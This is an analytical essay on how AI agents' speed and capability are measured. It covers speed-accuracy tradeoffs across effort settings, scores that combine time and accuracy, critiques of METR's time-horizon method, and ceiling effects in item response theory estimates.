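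Individual runs are less stable. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds that an agent's most expensive run on a problem generally costs twice as much as its cheapest. Evaluators need repeated runs to separate this variation from real differences, but *AgentTime* has only one run for each task and requested time.

Completion time also depends on when the clock starts and stops. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), starting the agent and its software took 31–48% of the total time on coding tasks. *SWE-Serve* includes set-up and marking in its times, while *cua-speedrun* excludes both, so their times are not directly comparable.

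Evaluators can run open-weight models on fixed hardware, but they can't control the servers behind most commercial models. For those, they can at least report the provider and the date, and prevent requests from being rerouted. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) describes experiments that sent every request to one named provider and disabled the alternatives. If these steps aren't enough, evaluators can use a simulated clock with a fixed time per token.

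Reporting tool delay separately helps, but subtracting it doesn't show how long the agent would take with faster tools. When Aggarwal and colleagues sped up the desktop, the desktop's average processing time fell from 12.7 to 0.3 seconds per task, but total time rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. GPT-6 Astra received screenshots before programs had responded to its clicks, so it took extra steps and waited longer.

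### Why deployed speed still matters

A company with a broken website has to wait for the servers as well as the model, so it needs completion times that include both. *ARE* (2025), which describes the simulation software behind Gaia2, treats generation speed as intrinsic to the model. That is hard to defend when one server setting can cause a fourfold slowdown, but counting generation time still makes sense for predicting what users will experience.

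METR's objection is therefore a good reason not to publish a single completion time as a model's speed, but it does little to justify discarding the times. A security team defending a network against an agent also cares about deployed speed, but the attacker chooses the provider. If the attacker can rent the ten-minute service, a test on the 40-minute service would lead the team to overestimate the time it has to respond by half an hour.

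## Whether faster agents are more or less able

One agent may finish sooner than another on an identical server because it understands the task and needs fewer steps, or because it skips checking its work. Suppose two new agents, again called A and B, each have a low and a high effort setting, and an evaluator runs both agents at both settings on the same tasks.

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
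| Agent A | 60% in 2 minutes | 70% in 8 minutes |
| Agent B | 75% in 1 minute | 85% in 4 minutes |

Each agent gains ten points of accuracy by taking four times as long. A's users can weigh that gain against the longer wait, but a buyer comparing the two agents has reason to choose B, because it is faster and more accurate than A at either setting.

An evaluator who tests each agent at only one setting could reach the wrong conclusion. If A's developer ships it at low effort and B's ships it at high effort, A scores 60% in two minutes and B scores 85% in four, so the slower agent looks more able. In the other three pairings of settings, the faster agent looks more able.

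Pooling the four results is even worse. Each agent's success rate rises by five points with every doubling of time. But A averages 65% in four minutes and B averages 80% in two (using geometric means of the times), so between the agents, a doubling of time is associated with a loss of 15 points. A straight line fitted to all four results rises by only one point per doubling, and the correlation between success and the logarithm of time is 0.12. Someone who saw only that correlation would conclude that time hardly matters.

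### What happens when people speed up

Psychologists have the same problem with exams, because people choose how fast to work. *Modeling the Intraindividual Relation of Ability and Speed within a Test* (Mutak, Krause and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes target ability, the highest level a person could reach, from effective ability, the level they show at their chosen pace. By analogy, METR gives agents generous token budgets to try to measure something like their target ability, while a run at a low effort setting measures effective ability.

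Measuring how much hurrying hurts a person's performance requires results at more than one pace. Researchers can impose different time limits, but the order in which people work under them may affect the results. Mutak and colleagues instead use people's changes of pace during a test. In their model, each student has a starting ability and speed, and both can rise or fall at a constant rate from the first question to the last. The researchers then check whether the students who sped up also lost ability.

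They applied it to the 2018 round of PISA, an international school test, using 12 mathematics and 20 science questions. The four data sets came from English-speaking North America and Spanish-speaking Latin America, with between 1,875 and 4,612 students in each. The correlation between change in speed and change in ability was negative in all four. It was strongest for North American mathematics (−0.89) and weakest for Latin American science (−0.26). A good many students still went against the trend and became faster and more accurate, or slower and less accurate:

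| Students whose speed and ability moved together | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 11.8% | 33% |
| Latin America | 27.2% | 47% |

Several things could explain these exceptions. A student whose concentration slips takes longer and makes more mistakes. People get quicker and more accurate as they practice a kind of question. Extra effort helps only those who can solve the question, and just makes the attempt longer for everyone else.

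The percentages are rough, because each student's trend rests on 12 or 20 answers, and a model that lets ability and speed change fitted the data only slightly better than van der Linden's model, which holds them constant. But other research that Mutak and colleagues review also gives mixed results. Domingue and colleagues (2022) analysed 29 data sets and found the speed-accuracy tradeoff in some tests but not in others, and the exceptions came mainly from older participants. Kang and colleagues (2022) found that people were most accurate at a middling pace on tasks that asked them to rotate shapes in their heads.

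Speed and effective ability at the start of the test were also negatively correlated between students in all four PISA data sets, so faster students tended to have lower ability. The relation within most students had the same sign, so the two are easy to confuse. The signs can also differ, as they do for agents A and B.

### Abler models write longer chains of thought

The best evidence on how ability and speed are related across language models comes from Xu and colleagues, who found that more able models tended to be slower on all four of their sets of mathematics problems. They set the correlation between ability and speed to −0.8 in simulations meant to resemble their real data, which gives a rough idea of the size of the real correlation.

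Xu and colleagues suggest that modelling length also offers insight into how much ability a model gains from the reasoning budget it chooses. The correlation helps predict which models are good, but it can't show this gain, because a given model might gain much more or much less than the correlation suggests if made to reason for longer.

Differences in training are the most obvious reason to doubt a causal reading. The models in the study range from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, to reasoning models such as QwQ-32B. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of reasoning, and the same training can teach them better ways to solve problems. Even comparing Microsoft's Phi-4 with Phi-4-reasoning, which are both in the study, wouldn't isolate the effect of length, because the additional training may also have changed the quality of the reasoning.

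The prompts also affected length. The version without a worked example told models to "be clear and concise", so a short chain may partly reflect that instruction. Another setting discouraged repetition. Without it, some models would have looped until they hit the token limit, and those loops might have made up many of the longest chains.

The weakest models may have strengthened the correlation in a different way. Typical chain length rose with the difficulty of the problem set, except on AIME25, the hardest. Xu and colleagues suspect that some models couldn't produce a valid chain of thought for these problems and gave short, wrong answers. If so, chain length on AIME25 partly reflects whether a model can attempt the problems, which would produce a negative correlation even if no capable model benefited from thinking longer.

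In figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Tülu 3 70B scored 43% on the hardest level of the MATH problems, while Claude 2 scored 12%. Tülu's outputs were nearly three times as long, but the models also come from different developers and are sixteen months apart (November 2024 and July 2023), so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gain came from length. On a set of mock AIME problems, Tülu's outputs were again nearly three times as long, but it scored only 4% compared with Claude's 3%.

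The negative correlation may not extend to agents that use tools. An agent has many more ways to waste time than a model answering a single mathematics question. In the previous section's comparisons of desktop and coding agents, some agents took about four times as long as others to reach nearly the same score.

### Changing the effort of a single agent

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by running one model at several effort settings, which keeps its training and its tasks the same. The 2025 and 2026 experiments that varied effort or available time found that the gain from increasing either depends heavily on the task. On Gaia2, GPT-5 at high effort did worse on timing scenarios but much better on scenarios that need a long series of actions. In *Timely Machine*, GPT-5.1 showed the ordinary speed-accuracy tradeoff, losing accuracy when it shortened its reasoning to meet time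 limits.

By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash was both faster and more accurate on OSWorld at medium effort than at low effort. Higher effort doesn't always mean a longer run, so evaluators should plot success against measured time rather than the effort setting.

More time also often makes no difference, as on most tasks in *AgentTime*. A request for more time is not quite the same as a higher effort setting, but the result fits the observation about exams that effort helps only on questions a person is capable of answering.

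Suppose an agent always passes 40 out of 100 tasks and never passes another 30. Of the remaining 30, it passes 10 at low effort and 20 at high effort. High effort raises its success rate from 50% to 60%, though the agent probably spends more time on all 100 tasks. If the evaluator replaces 20 of those remaining 30 tasks with impossible ones, the gain shrinks from ten points to about three. The value of extra time therefore depends on both the agent and the tasks. A developer who wants extra reasoning to look worthwhile could choose tasks just beyond what the agent can do at low effort.

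### Scores that combine speed and accuracy

Psychologists have devised several formulas that turn accuracy and time into a single score. If p is the success rate and t̄ is the average time, three common ones are:

$$\text{Inverse efficiency}=\frac{\bar t_{\text{correct}}}{p}$$

$$\text{Rate correct}=\frac{\text{number correct}}{\text{total time}}$$

$$\text{Balanced integration}=z(p)-z(\bar t_{\text{correct}})$$

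Inverse efficiency and balanced integration normally use only the times of correct answers, while rate correct counts time spent on wrong answers too. The function z gives the number of standard deviations by which a result exceeds the average of all the results in the comparison. A low inverse efficiency is good, whereas the other two scores should be high. If right and wrong runs take equally long, agents A and B score as follows:

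| | Inverse efficiency (minutes) | Rate correct (per hour) | Balanced integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, low effort | 3.3 | 18 | −0.73 |
| A, high effort | 11.4 | 5.3 | −1.86 |
| B, low effort | 1.3 | 45 | 1.30 |
| B, high effort | 4.7 | 12.8 | 1.29 |

The scores rank A at low effort and B at high effort differently. Inverse efficiency and rate correct both put A ahead because it finishes its runs in half the time, even though only 60% of them succeed. Balanced integration puts B well ahead. Rate correct suits someone with thousands of small jobs who can easily spot and discard failures. It would mislead the company with the broken website, which has one job and needs it done properly.

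Balanced integration rewards very fast, careless work less heavily, but an agent's score depends on which other agents are in the comparison. Suppose the evaluator adds an agent that succeeds on 75% of runs and takes an hour. The differences between the other agents' times are now small by comparison, so accuracy counts for more. A's score at low effort drops from −0.73 to −1.03, while its score at high effort rises from −1.86 to −0.06. Adding the slow agent has changed A's better setting from low to high, even though A's own results are the same. This makes the score a poor basis for tracking agents over several years.

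Inverse efficiency has a different weakness. It ignores the time spent on failed runs, which can be long for agents. For example, one agent might pass half its runs, taking five minutes when it succeeds and 55 when it fails, while another also passes half but always takes 20 minutes. Their inverse efficiency scores are 10 and 40 minutes, and lower is better, so the first agent ranks higher. But the first agent needs an average of 60 minutes of running time per success, while the second needs 40.

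None of these scores cancels out the speed-accuracy tradeoff in general. A score that did would be the same for A at both settings, because the agent hasn't changed. Only B's balanced integration scores come close to matching, and they do so by coincidence.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, combines success with efficiency by comparing the number of actions an agent takes with the number human players take. Like a count of steps, this measure is unaffected by server speed but ignores thinking time. An agent that thinks for ten minutes before each of 40 moves takes nearly seven hours, while one that needs 200 moves at a second each takes just over three minutes. The first agent takes 120 times as long but is five times as efficient when measured by moves.

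More reasoning can therefore lead the same agent to use fewer actions but take more time. Counting actions suits a test of how quickly an agent learns the rules of an unfamiliar game, because each move gives it more evidence. But the count is weak evidence of whether the agent could act in time if the game kept running while it reasoned.

### Several effort levels on the same tasks

To separate the two relations, an evaluator needs to run every agent at several effort levels on the same tasks, with the same tools and server conditions, and record the time and result of each run. The evaluator can then fit a line to each agent's results:

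$$p_i(t)=a_i+b_i\log_2\!\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)$$

Here p is agent i's success rate when it takes time t, and a is its success rate at a shared reference time t₀. The slope, b, is the number of percentage points it gains each time it doubles its time. With a reference time of four minutes, a is 65% for agent A and 85% for agent B, and b is five points for both. So B leads by 20 points when both take four minutes, but by only 15 when both are at the same effort setting, because B takes less time than A at each setting.

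If the lines continued, A would need 64 minutes to match B's 85%, but it might never reach that score because accuracy tends to level off. Two settings aren't enough to show where that happens, so evaluators should use at least three, and preferably more, and fit a curve if the results don't follow a straight line. Agents can start afresh each time, so they can repeat a task at another setting without the effects of practice or tiredness that students would have.

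With 100 independent runs at each setting, A's ten-point gain has a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to 23 points, so it could be chance. With 600 runs, the interval narrows to roughly 5 to 15. Repeated runs on one task are not fully independent, so the true intervals are wider, but using the same tasks at every setting narrows them because differences in difficulty largely cancel out.

An evaluator fitting a joint model also has to specify which results belong to the same agent. If each effort setting were entered as a separate test taker, the estimated correlation would mix the gain from slowing down with the differences between agents, as the 0.12 for A and B does. Giving each agent its own slope separates these two effects. With such curves for a few dozen unrelated agents, evaluators could test whether more able agents tend to work faster or slower at their default settings.

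## Whether human time tracks what is hard for an agent

A time horizon means little unless tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. METR's curve makes the stronger assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average slope for METR's own tasks, which implies that each doubling multiplies an agent's odds of failing by about 1.8. An agent that passes half its runs on one-hour tasks should then pass about 35% on two-hour tasks and 14% on eight-hour tasks.

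METR usually responds to doubts about its human times by arguing that its estimated growth rate would be right even if the absolute values were far off. This argument holds for any error that multiplies all the times by the same factor. It may fail if human time predicts difficulty better at some task lengths than at others, or if the relationship between human time and difficulty differs between kinds of work.

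### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption of equal steps on METR's 228 tasks, using the results of 26 AI models. They kept the logistic curve but replaced the logarithm of human time with a function f whose shape depends on the data:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\theta_i-\beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here p is the chance that agent i passes a task that takes a person time t, θ is the agent's ability, and β is a slope that all agents share. The function f is a spline, a smooth curve built from simpler pieces. It can rise faster in some places than in others, but it can't fall. If f is a straight line, the formula is METR's curve with a shared slope.

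A second version of the model also allows for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, and for similarities between tasks in the same family. In that version, f converts human time into the average difficulty for AI of tasks of that length.

To test the statistical models, the researchers split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. They scored the predictions on 12 measures that penalise overconfidence. The baseline was a straight-line model with a shared slope, which had beaten METR's original method on 11 of the 12. Both spline models beat this baseline on all 12. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual AI models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

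The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. This means that in METR's suite, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes 3 minutes. This could be true of software work in general, or it could result from which tasks METR collected.

To illustrate the effect on horizons, suppose the average difficulty is 0 for three-minute tasks, 0.3 for 30-minute tasks and 2 for five-hour tasks, and that agents' success rates follow the Rasch curve.

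| Agent's 50% horizon | Passes 3-minute tasks | Passes 30-minute tasks | Passes 5-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50% | 43% | 12% |
| 30 minutes | 57% | 50% | 15% |
| 5 hours | 88% | 85% | 50% |

Each step down the table multiplies the horizon by ten, so the two steps look the same size on the logarithmic axis of METR's chart. But going from 3 to 30 minutes takes a gain in ability of only 0.3 and adds three to seven percentage points to the success rates, while going from 30 minutes to five hours takes a gain of 1.7 and adds 31 to 35 points.

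This does little to weaken METR's claim about recent growth. Some of the corrected horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals, but only for models from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the straight-line and spline methods give nearly the same horizons. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

They are more worried about longer tasks. METR's tasks extend to about 30 hours, and f may not stay straight beyond that. If it flattened out again, a small improvement could take an agent from a horizon of 30 hours to one of 300. If it became steeper, horizons could stall while agents kept improving. The best horizon is already 27 hours, so forecasts of month-long tasks depend on a part of the curve that nobody has measured. Even within this range, 29% of the human times are expert estimates rather than averages of timed attempts, and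 the share is much higher for the longest tasks.

### Nearly the same chart from Rasch abilities

The spline model also estimates each agent's ability, θ. Nguyen and Fithian converted these abilities into minutes using two constants chosen to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The resulting chart was almost identical to METR's (R² = 0.996) and visibly closer to it than their own corrected horizons were.

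METR's method estimates an agent's ability from its results on every task, so a flat stretch in part of the range barely changes the estimate. It then converts that ability into minutes as if the flat stretch didn't exist. METR's chart is therefore very nearly a chart of Rasch ability labelled in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian think it may still be a valuable measurement, but that it shouldn't be called a time horizon if f is curved.

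This helps METR's argument about growth, because exponential growth in the horizon corresponds to steady growth in an ability that doesn't depend on an exact conversion from human time. It isn't independent confirmation, because both charts use the same runs on the same tasks. It also raises the question of whether a steady rise in Rasch ability means steady progress.

### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

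To say whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down, we need a scale on which each additional unit means the same amount of improvement. Celsius works this way for temperature, since going from 20 to 30 degrees is the same increase as going from 30 to 40. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much.

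In item response theory, the size of a step on the ability scale depends on the curve the statistician chooses. The logistic curve makes a rise in success rate from 27% to 50% worth one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% worth two. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark results just as well, but would space the models differently. Lewis thinks the choice of curve matters for comparisons between neighbouring models but changes the overall trend very little.

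A more serious problem is that people design benchmarks to distinguish between current models. If the tests change along with the models, the new tests can make the rate of progress appear to change. Both METR's horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, show progress accelerating in 2024. Lewis argues that the two may share a measurement artefact, so their agreement is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems.

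Measuring in hours of human time doesn't solve the problem either. METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined.

Hours do have equal intervals and a true zero, though, so Lewis's argument doesn't undermine METR's doubling time as a statement about task length. It does mean that a doubled horizon can't be read as doubled capability. Hours are enough for a company that wants to know when agents could take on month-long projects, but judging whether AI research is running into diminishing returns requires the capability scale that Lewis says doesn't exist.

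### Inferring human time from agents' results

If the time a task takes people is closely related to how hard it is for AI models, evaluators should be able to estimate that time from how often models pass the task. They would then not need to pay people to attempt each task.

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) combined results from METR's 170 original tasks with results from four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (machine learning competitions), GDPval (work tasks from 44 occupations) and Cybench (security challenges). It fitted an item response theory (IRT) model to the passes and fails, which placed every task on one difficulty scale. Using METR's tasks, it then fitted a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. The line accounted for 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human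 time. A task three units harder than a ten-minute task should take a person nearly two hours, since 2.26³ is about 11.5.

An R² of 0.81 over a range from seconds to many hours is compatible with Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch, because a line can fit well overall but poorly in one part of the range.

Applying the line to other benchmarks is a more demanding test. On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted times rose with the rough time categories that human annotators had assigned. On Cybench, 92.3% of predictions were between half and twice the time of the first human solvers, although the R² was only 0.45. Liu and colleagues left out Cybench challenges that no model had solved, because their difficulty estimates would have been unreliable, so the test doesn't cover the hardest ones.

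From these results, BRIDGE estimates that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months, close to the seven months in METR's original paper. It puts the horizon of its highest-ranked model, Claude Opus 4.5, at roughly two hours, while METR's own estimate was nearly five. METR's reply would lead us to expect similar growth rates despite such different levels. But BRIDGE takes its conversion from METR's human times, so it can't show that those times are right.

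BRIDGE also assumes that the same conversion holds for every kind of task. If people fill in an online form in two minutes but most models fail because they click in the wrong place, BRIDGE would estimate that the form takes people hours.

### Screens, videos and freelance jobs

In July 2025 METR compared time horizons across nine existing benchmarks. They were 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, competition mathematics and science questions, but 40 to 100 times shorter for OSWorld and WebArena, in which agents use desktop programs and websites. The OSWorld paper had attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, an error that has little to do with how long the task takes a person.

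METR's reply is persuasive for computer use, where horizons were growing about as fast as the others. A gap of 40 to 100 times is only five to seven doublings, or about two years if horizons double every four months. But growth is slower in some domains. METR found that the horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months, and at that rate closing a hundredfold gap would take 11 years.

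The comparison relies on much rougher data than METR's main study. For the MATH problems, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself. OSWorld's results did not include scores for individual tasks, so METR used the slope from its own suite. The OSWorld estimate therefore assumes the relationship in doubt, that agents' success rates fall as steeply with task length there as they do on METR's software tasks.

In METR's tests, the time a task takes a human sometimes had little or no relationship to a model's success. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, which records how much of each video is relevant to the question. Each doubling of the relevant length changed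 the success rate by about −0.9 percentage points (95% interval −2.1 to 0.3), so length may have had no effect. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps to the work, because the question stays about the same length.

SWE-Lancer consists of real freelance programming jobs with known prices. The price of a job also had no significant relationship with the success rate of OpenAI's o1. This surprised METR because the jobs resemble its own tasks.

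These results show that evaluators shouldn't substitute other quantities for human time without checking them first. They aren't direct evidence against human time itself, since neither video length nor price measures it. A person who can skip through a one-hour video may answer a question about it in a minute, and a client may pay more for an urgent job than a long one.

Mertens and colleagues' *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which draws on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks, is more troubling for METR. According to Nguyen and Fithian, it found that human time itself poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Similarly, BRIDGE found that success rates fell less steeply with estimated human time on GDPval's office work than on METR's tasks.

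If human time hardly affects success, a small improvement in an agent can lengthen its horizon greatly. Suppose an agent with a one-hour horizon improves enough to pass 55% of one-hour tasks instead of 50%. With METR's slope, where each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8, its horizon grows by about 26%. If each doubling multiplies the odds by only 1.1, the same improvement makes the horizon more than four times as long. The growth rate is then as unreliable as the level, so METR's reply fails. METR doesn't report horizons for a benchmark when most models' odds of failure rise by a factor of less than 1.28 per doubling, and suggests that a plain success rate may be more informative there.

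### From test tasks to real work

Unlike the tasks in METR's main suite, much professional work has no answer that a program can check, and models did badly on the judgement tasks that Kinniment and colleagues set them. An experienced researcher might take eight hours either to design an evaluation or to fix a complicated program, but an agent might be good only at fixing the program. One likely reason, which Newsroom America notes, is that developers can most easily use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with automatic rewards) where a computer can mark the answers.

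How easily work can be checked could also affect growth rates. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress accelerated on three metrics concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warns that it may not have accelerated in the same way on work that is harder to check. If so, METR's doubling time could be right for software but wrong for research management, even if the human times are accurate.

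OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help, with the tasks split into two groups by how long they would take a person. The horizons in the table below come from fitting a logistic curve through the midpoints of the two groups.

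| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) concludes from figures like these that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do at work. Naam finds that, at 80% success, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios rise to 133 and 177 if the best model available on 1 September is used for the comparison. That model's estimated horizon was 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons would be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

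For Google, Naam cites the documentation of its Gemini 4 Argon model. The safety report in that documentation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), reports that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but finds no significant end-to-end acceleration.

The METR horizons in Naam's ratios are estimates made by converting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not direct measurements, so they include the errors of that conversion.

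The choice of 80% also matters a great deal. OpenAI's success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so the curve reaches 80% only when extrapolated to tasks much shorter than the two-hour tasks where these figures begin. If agents had completed 31% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have doubled from 16 minutes to 32, even though the agents had done worse. At 50%, which is close to the actual results, METR's best horizon of 27 hours is still about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours.

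Part of the twelvefold gap may arise because METR and OpenAI base their estimates on different people. METR times outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on some of METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task it counts as two hours might take METR's contractors ten hours or more, which would explain much of the gap.

METR's scorer also checks whether the agent met a fixed standard, while OpenAI counts tasks completed without human intervention. Under OpenAI's measure, a task can fail to count as a success because a researcher stepped in to change the goal or asked for something that turned out to be impossible. If one task in ten can't be done as requested, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than one in five can't be done, the agent has no 80% horizon.

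Naam also challenges METR's reply about growth, finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. In the table, it rose by less than a third from March to October, which is also well below the trend. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold over those seven months, doubling about every five months, compared with METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. OpenAI's data therefore fit METR's claim about growth fairly well at 50% and badly at 80%, although two data points are weak evidence for either conclusion.

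The kind of work mattered at least as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes. Monitoring may resemble the long videos, because watching a training run for four hours takes a lot of a person's time without necessarily adding difficult steps. An average horizon also depends on the mix of jobs that researchers give the agents, which is likely to change as they learn what the agents can do. Finding out how much METR's horizons overstate performance at work would require running the same model on METR's tasks and on a fixed sample of a company's jobs, and timing people with similar experience on both.

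## What happens when an agent passes or fails almost everything

Item response theory (IRT) estimates an agent's ability from the mixture of tasks it passes and fails, so it breaks down when an agent passes everything. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks, all with difficulty b = 0, and passes every one. In the Rasch model, the probability of this result is

$$P(20\text{ of }20)=\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}\right)^{20}$$

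The probability of passing all 20 tasks is 8% for an agent with θ = 2, 38% for θ = 3, 87% for θ = 5 and 99.9% for θ = 10. The usual estimate is the θ that makes the observed result most probable, but here a higher θ always makes it more probable, so the estimate has no finite value. The same is true for an agent that fails all 20 tasks, because a lower θ always makes that result more probable. Running each task six times doesn't help if all 120 runs succeed.

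A perfect score rules out low abilities, because an agent with θ below about 1.8 would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 20 tasks. If these were eight-hour tasks and METR's average slope held, the agent's 50% horizon would be at least 69 hours, and the score would set no upper limit. Even that lower bound assumes the curve keeps its shape well beyond the length of any task in the test, and METR's data already show a flat stretch at shorter lengths.

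Evaluators can get a finite estimate by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve. If the curve has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the most probable ability after a perfect score is 2.1, but this rises to 3.2 if the standard deviation is 2. The agent's results are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed standard deviation.

Some researchers leave out the extreme cases, as Xu and colleagues did with language models that got nothing right. This keeps the estimates finite but removes the weakest models from the comparison.

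Scores just short of perfect are only slightly more useful than perfect ones. A task five units too easy adds less than 0.007 to the precision of an ability estimate, while a well-matched task adds 0.25. An evaluator would need 38 of the easy tasks to learn as much as from one well-matched task.

### Two perfect scores at different speeds

Suppose two agents both pass all 20 tasks, one with a median time of 10 minutes and the other 40. A joint model of speed and accuracy can easily separate their speeds, which differ by ln 4 (about 1.4) on a log scale. But their pass/fail results are identical, so the model can separate their abilities only through ρ, the correlation between ability and speed across agents.

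The table shows the most probable abilities, assuming that ability and speed both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that an agent of average speed takes 20 minutes.

| Correlation ρ | 10-minute agent | 40-minute agent |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.79 | 2.05 |
| 0 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| +0.5 | 2.05 | 1.79 |

If slower agents tend to be abler, the model ranks the slower agent higher. If faster agents tend to be abler, it ranks the faster one higher by the same margin. (The average of the two estimates is lower when ρ isn't zero because knowing an agent's speed narrows the range of abilities that the model considers likely in advance.)

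Speed may help distinguish between agents that pass or fail almost everything. A child who answers 7 × 8 at once has probably memorised the times table, while one who needs ten seconds may be adding up sevens. The quicker child will probably find long multiplication easier. Practice makes children both faster and more accurate at arithmetic, so ρ, the correlation between speed and ability, is positive. On competition mathematics, however, more capable language models wrote longer chains of thought, so ρ was negative. Evaluators therefore can't assume the sign of ρ for a new kind of task. Estimating it requires agents that pass some tasks and fail others, and the relation may not hold for agents that pass almost all of them.

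The evaluator could find out by giving both agents 20 harder tasks, with b = 3. If the fast agent passes 15 and the slow one passes seven, their estimated abilities on those tasks are 4.1 and 2.4, which reverses the joint model's ranking with ρ = −0.5. The evaluator would also learn what each agent can do beyond the range of the old test.

The times on the easy tasks still matter to a user with a deadline. If run times are log-normal with σ = 0.8, the fast agent delivers a correct result within 20 minutes on 81% of runs and the slow one on 19%. This difference is a good reason to buy the fast agent for these tasks, but it doesn't show which agent could do harder ones.

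### METR's suite reaches its ceiling

On an ordinary benchmark, the scores of the best models bunch together near the maximum. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR's time horizons instead get very wide confidence intervals, because once an agent solves the hardest tasks, the results put no upper bound on its ability. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was 12 hours of human time, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

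The lopsidedness arises partly because METR calculates the interval from random samples in which some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. Suppose an agent passes every short task and fails only two of the 20 longest. If each sample includes 20 draws from those long tasks, about 12% of samples will include neither failed task. The agent has a perfect score in those samples, so its horizon has no finite value. A 95% interval leaves out only the top 2.5% of samples, so this agent's interval has no upper limit.

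Cotra reports that METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. With so few tasks, the success rate depends heavily on which ones are included. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed Opus 4.6's time horizon, then about 14.5 hours, to eight or 20.

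The later figure of 12 hours probably reflects METR's correction of a mistake in its regularisation in March 2026. Regularisation is a penalty that keeps the fitted values moderate, much like the assumed bell curve for a perfect score. The choice of penalty or curve matters most when the data provide little information.

Noise at the ceiling also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a year before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about an hour. Based on those two models alone, horizons doubled every five months if Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, or every two months if it had a horizon of 66 hours. Lee therefore thinks the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

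Adding long tasks had already helped with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. When METR roughly doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more in January, the upper end of that model's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But models improved faster than the suite grew. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described Mythos as the last point on the chart.

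The harder tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November made it possible to measure the best public models again, with horizons of up to 27 hours. According to Newsroom America, they include more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons quadruple in about seven months, so METR may soon need longer tasks again.

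Timing people on those tasks will be expensive. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Timing three people on each of 20 such tasks would cost $480,000 even if they all succeeded. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to quit their jobs to take part.

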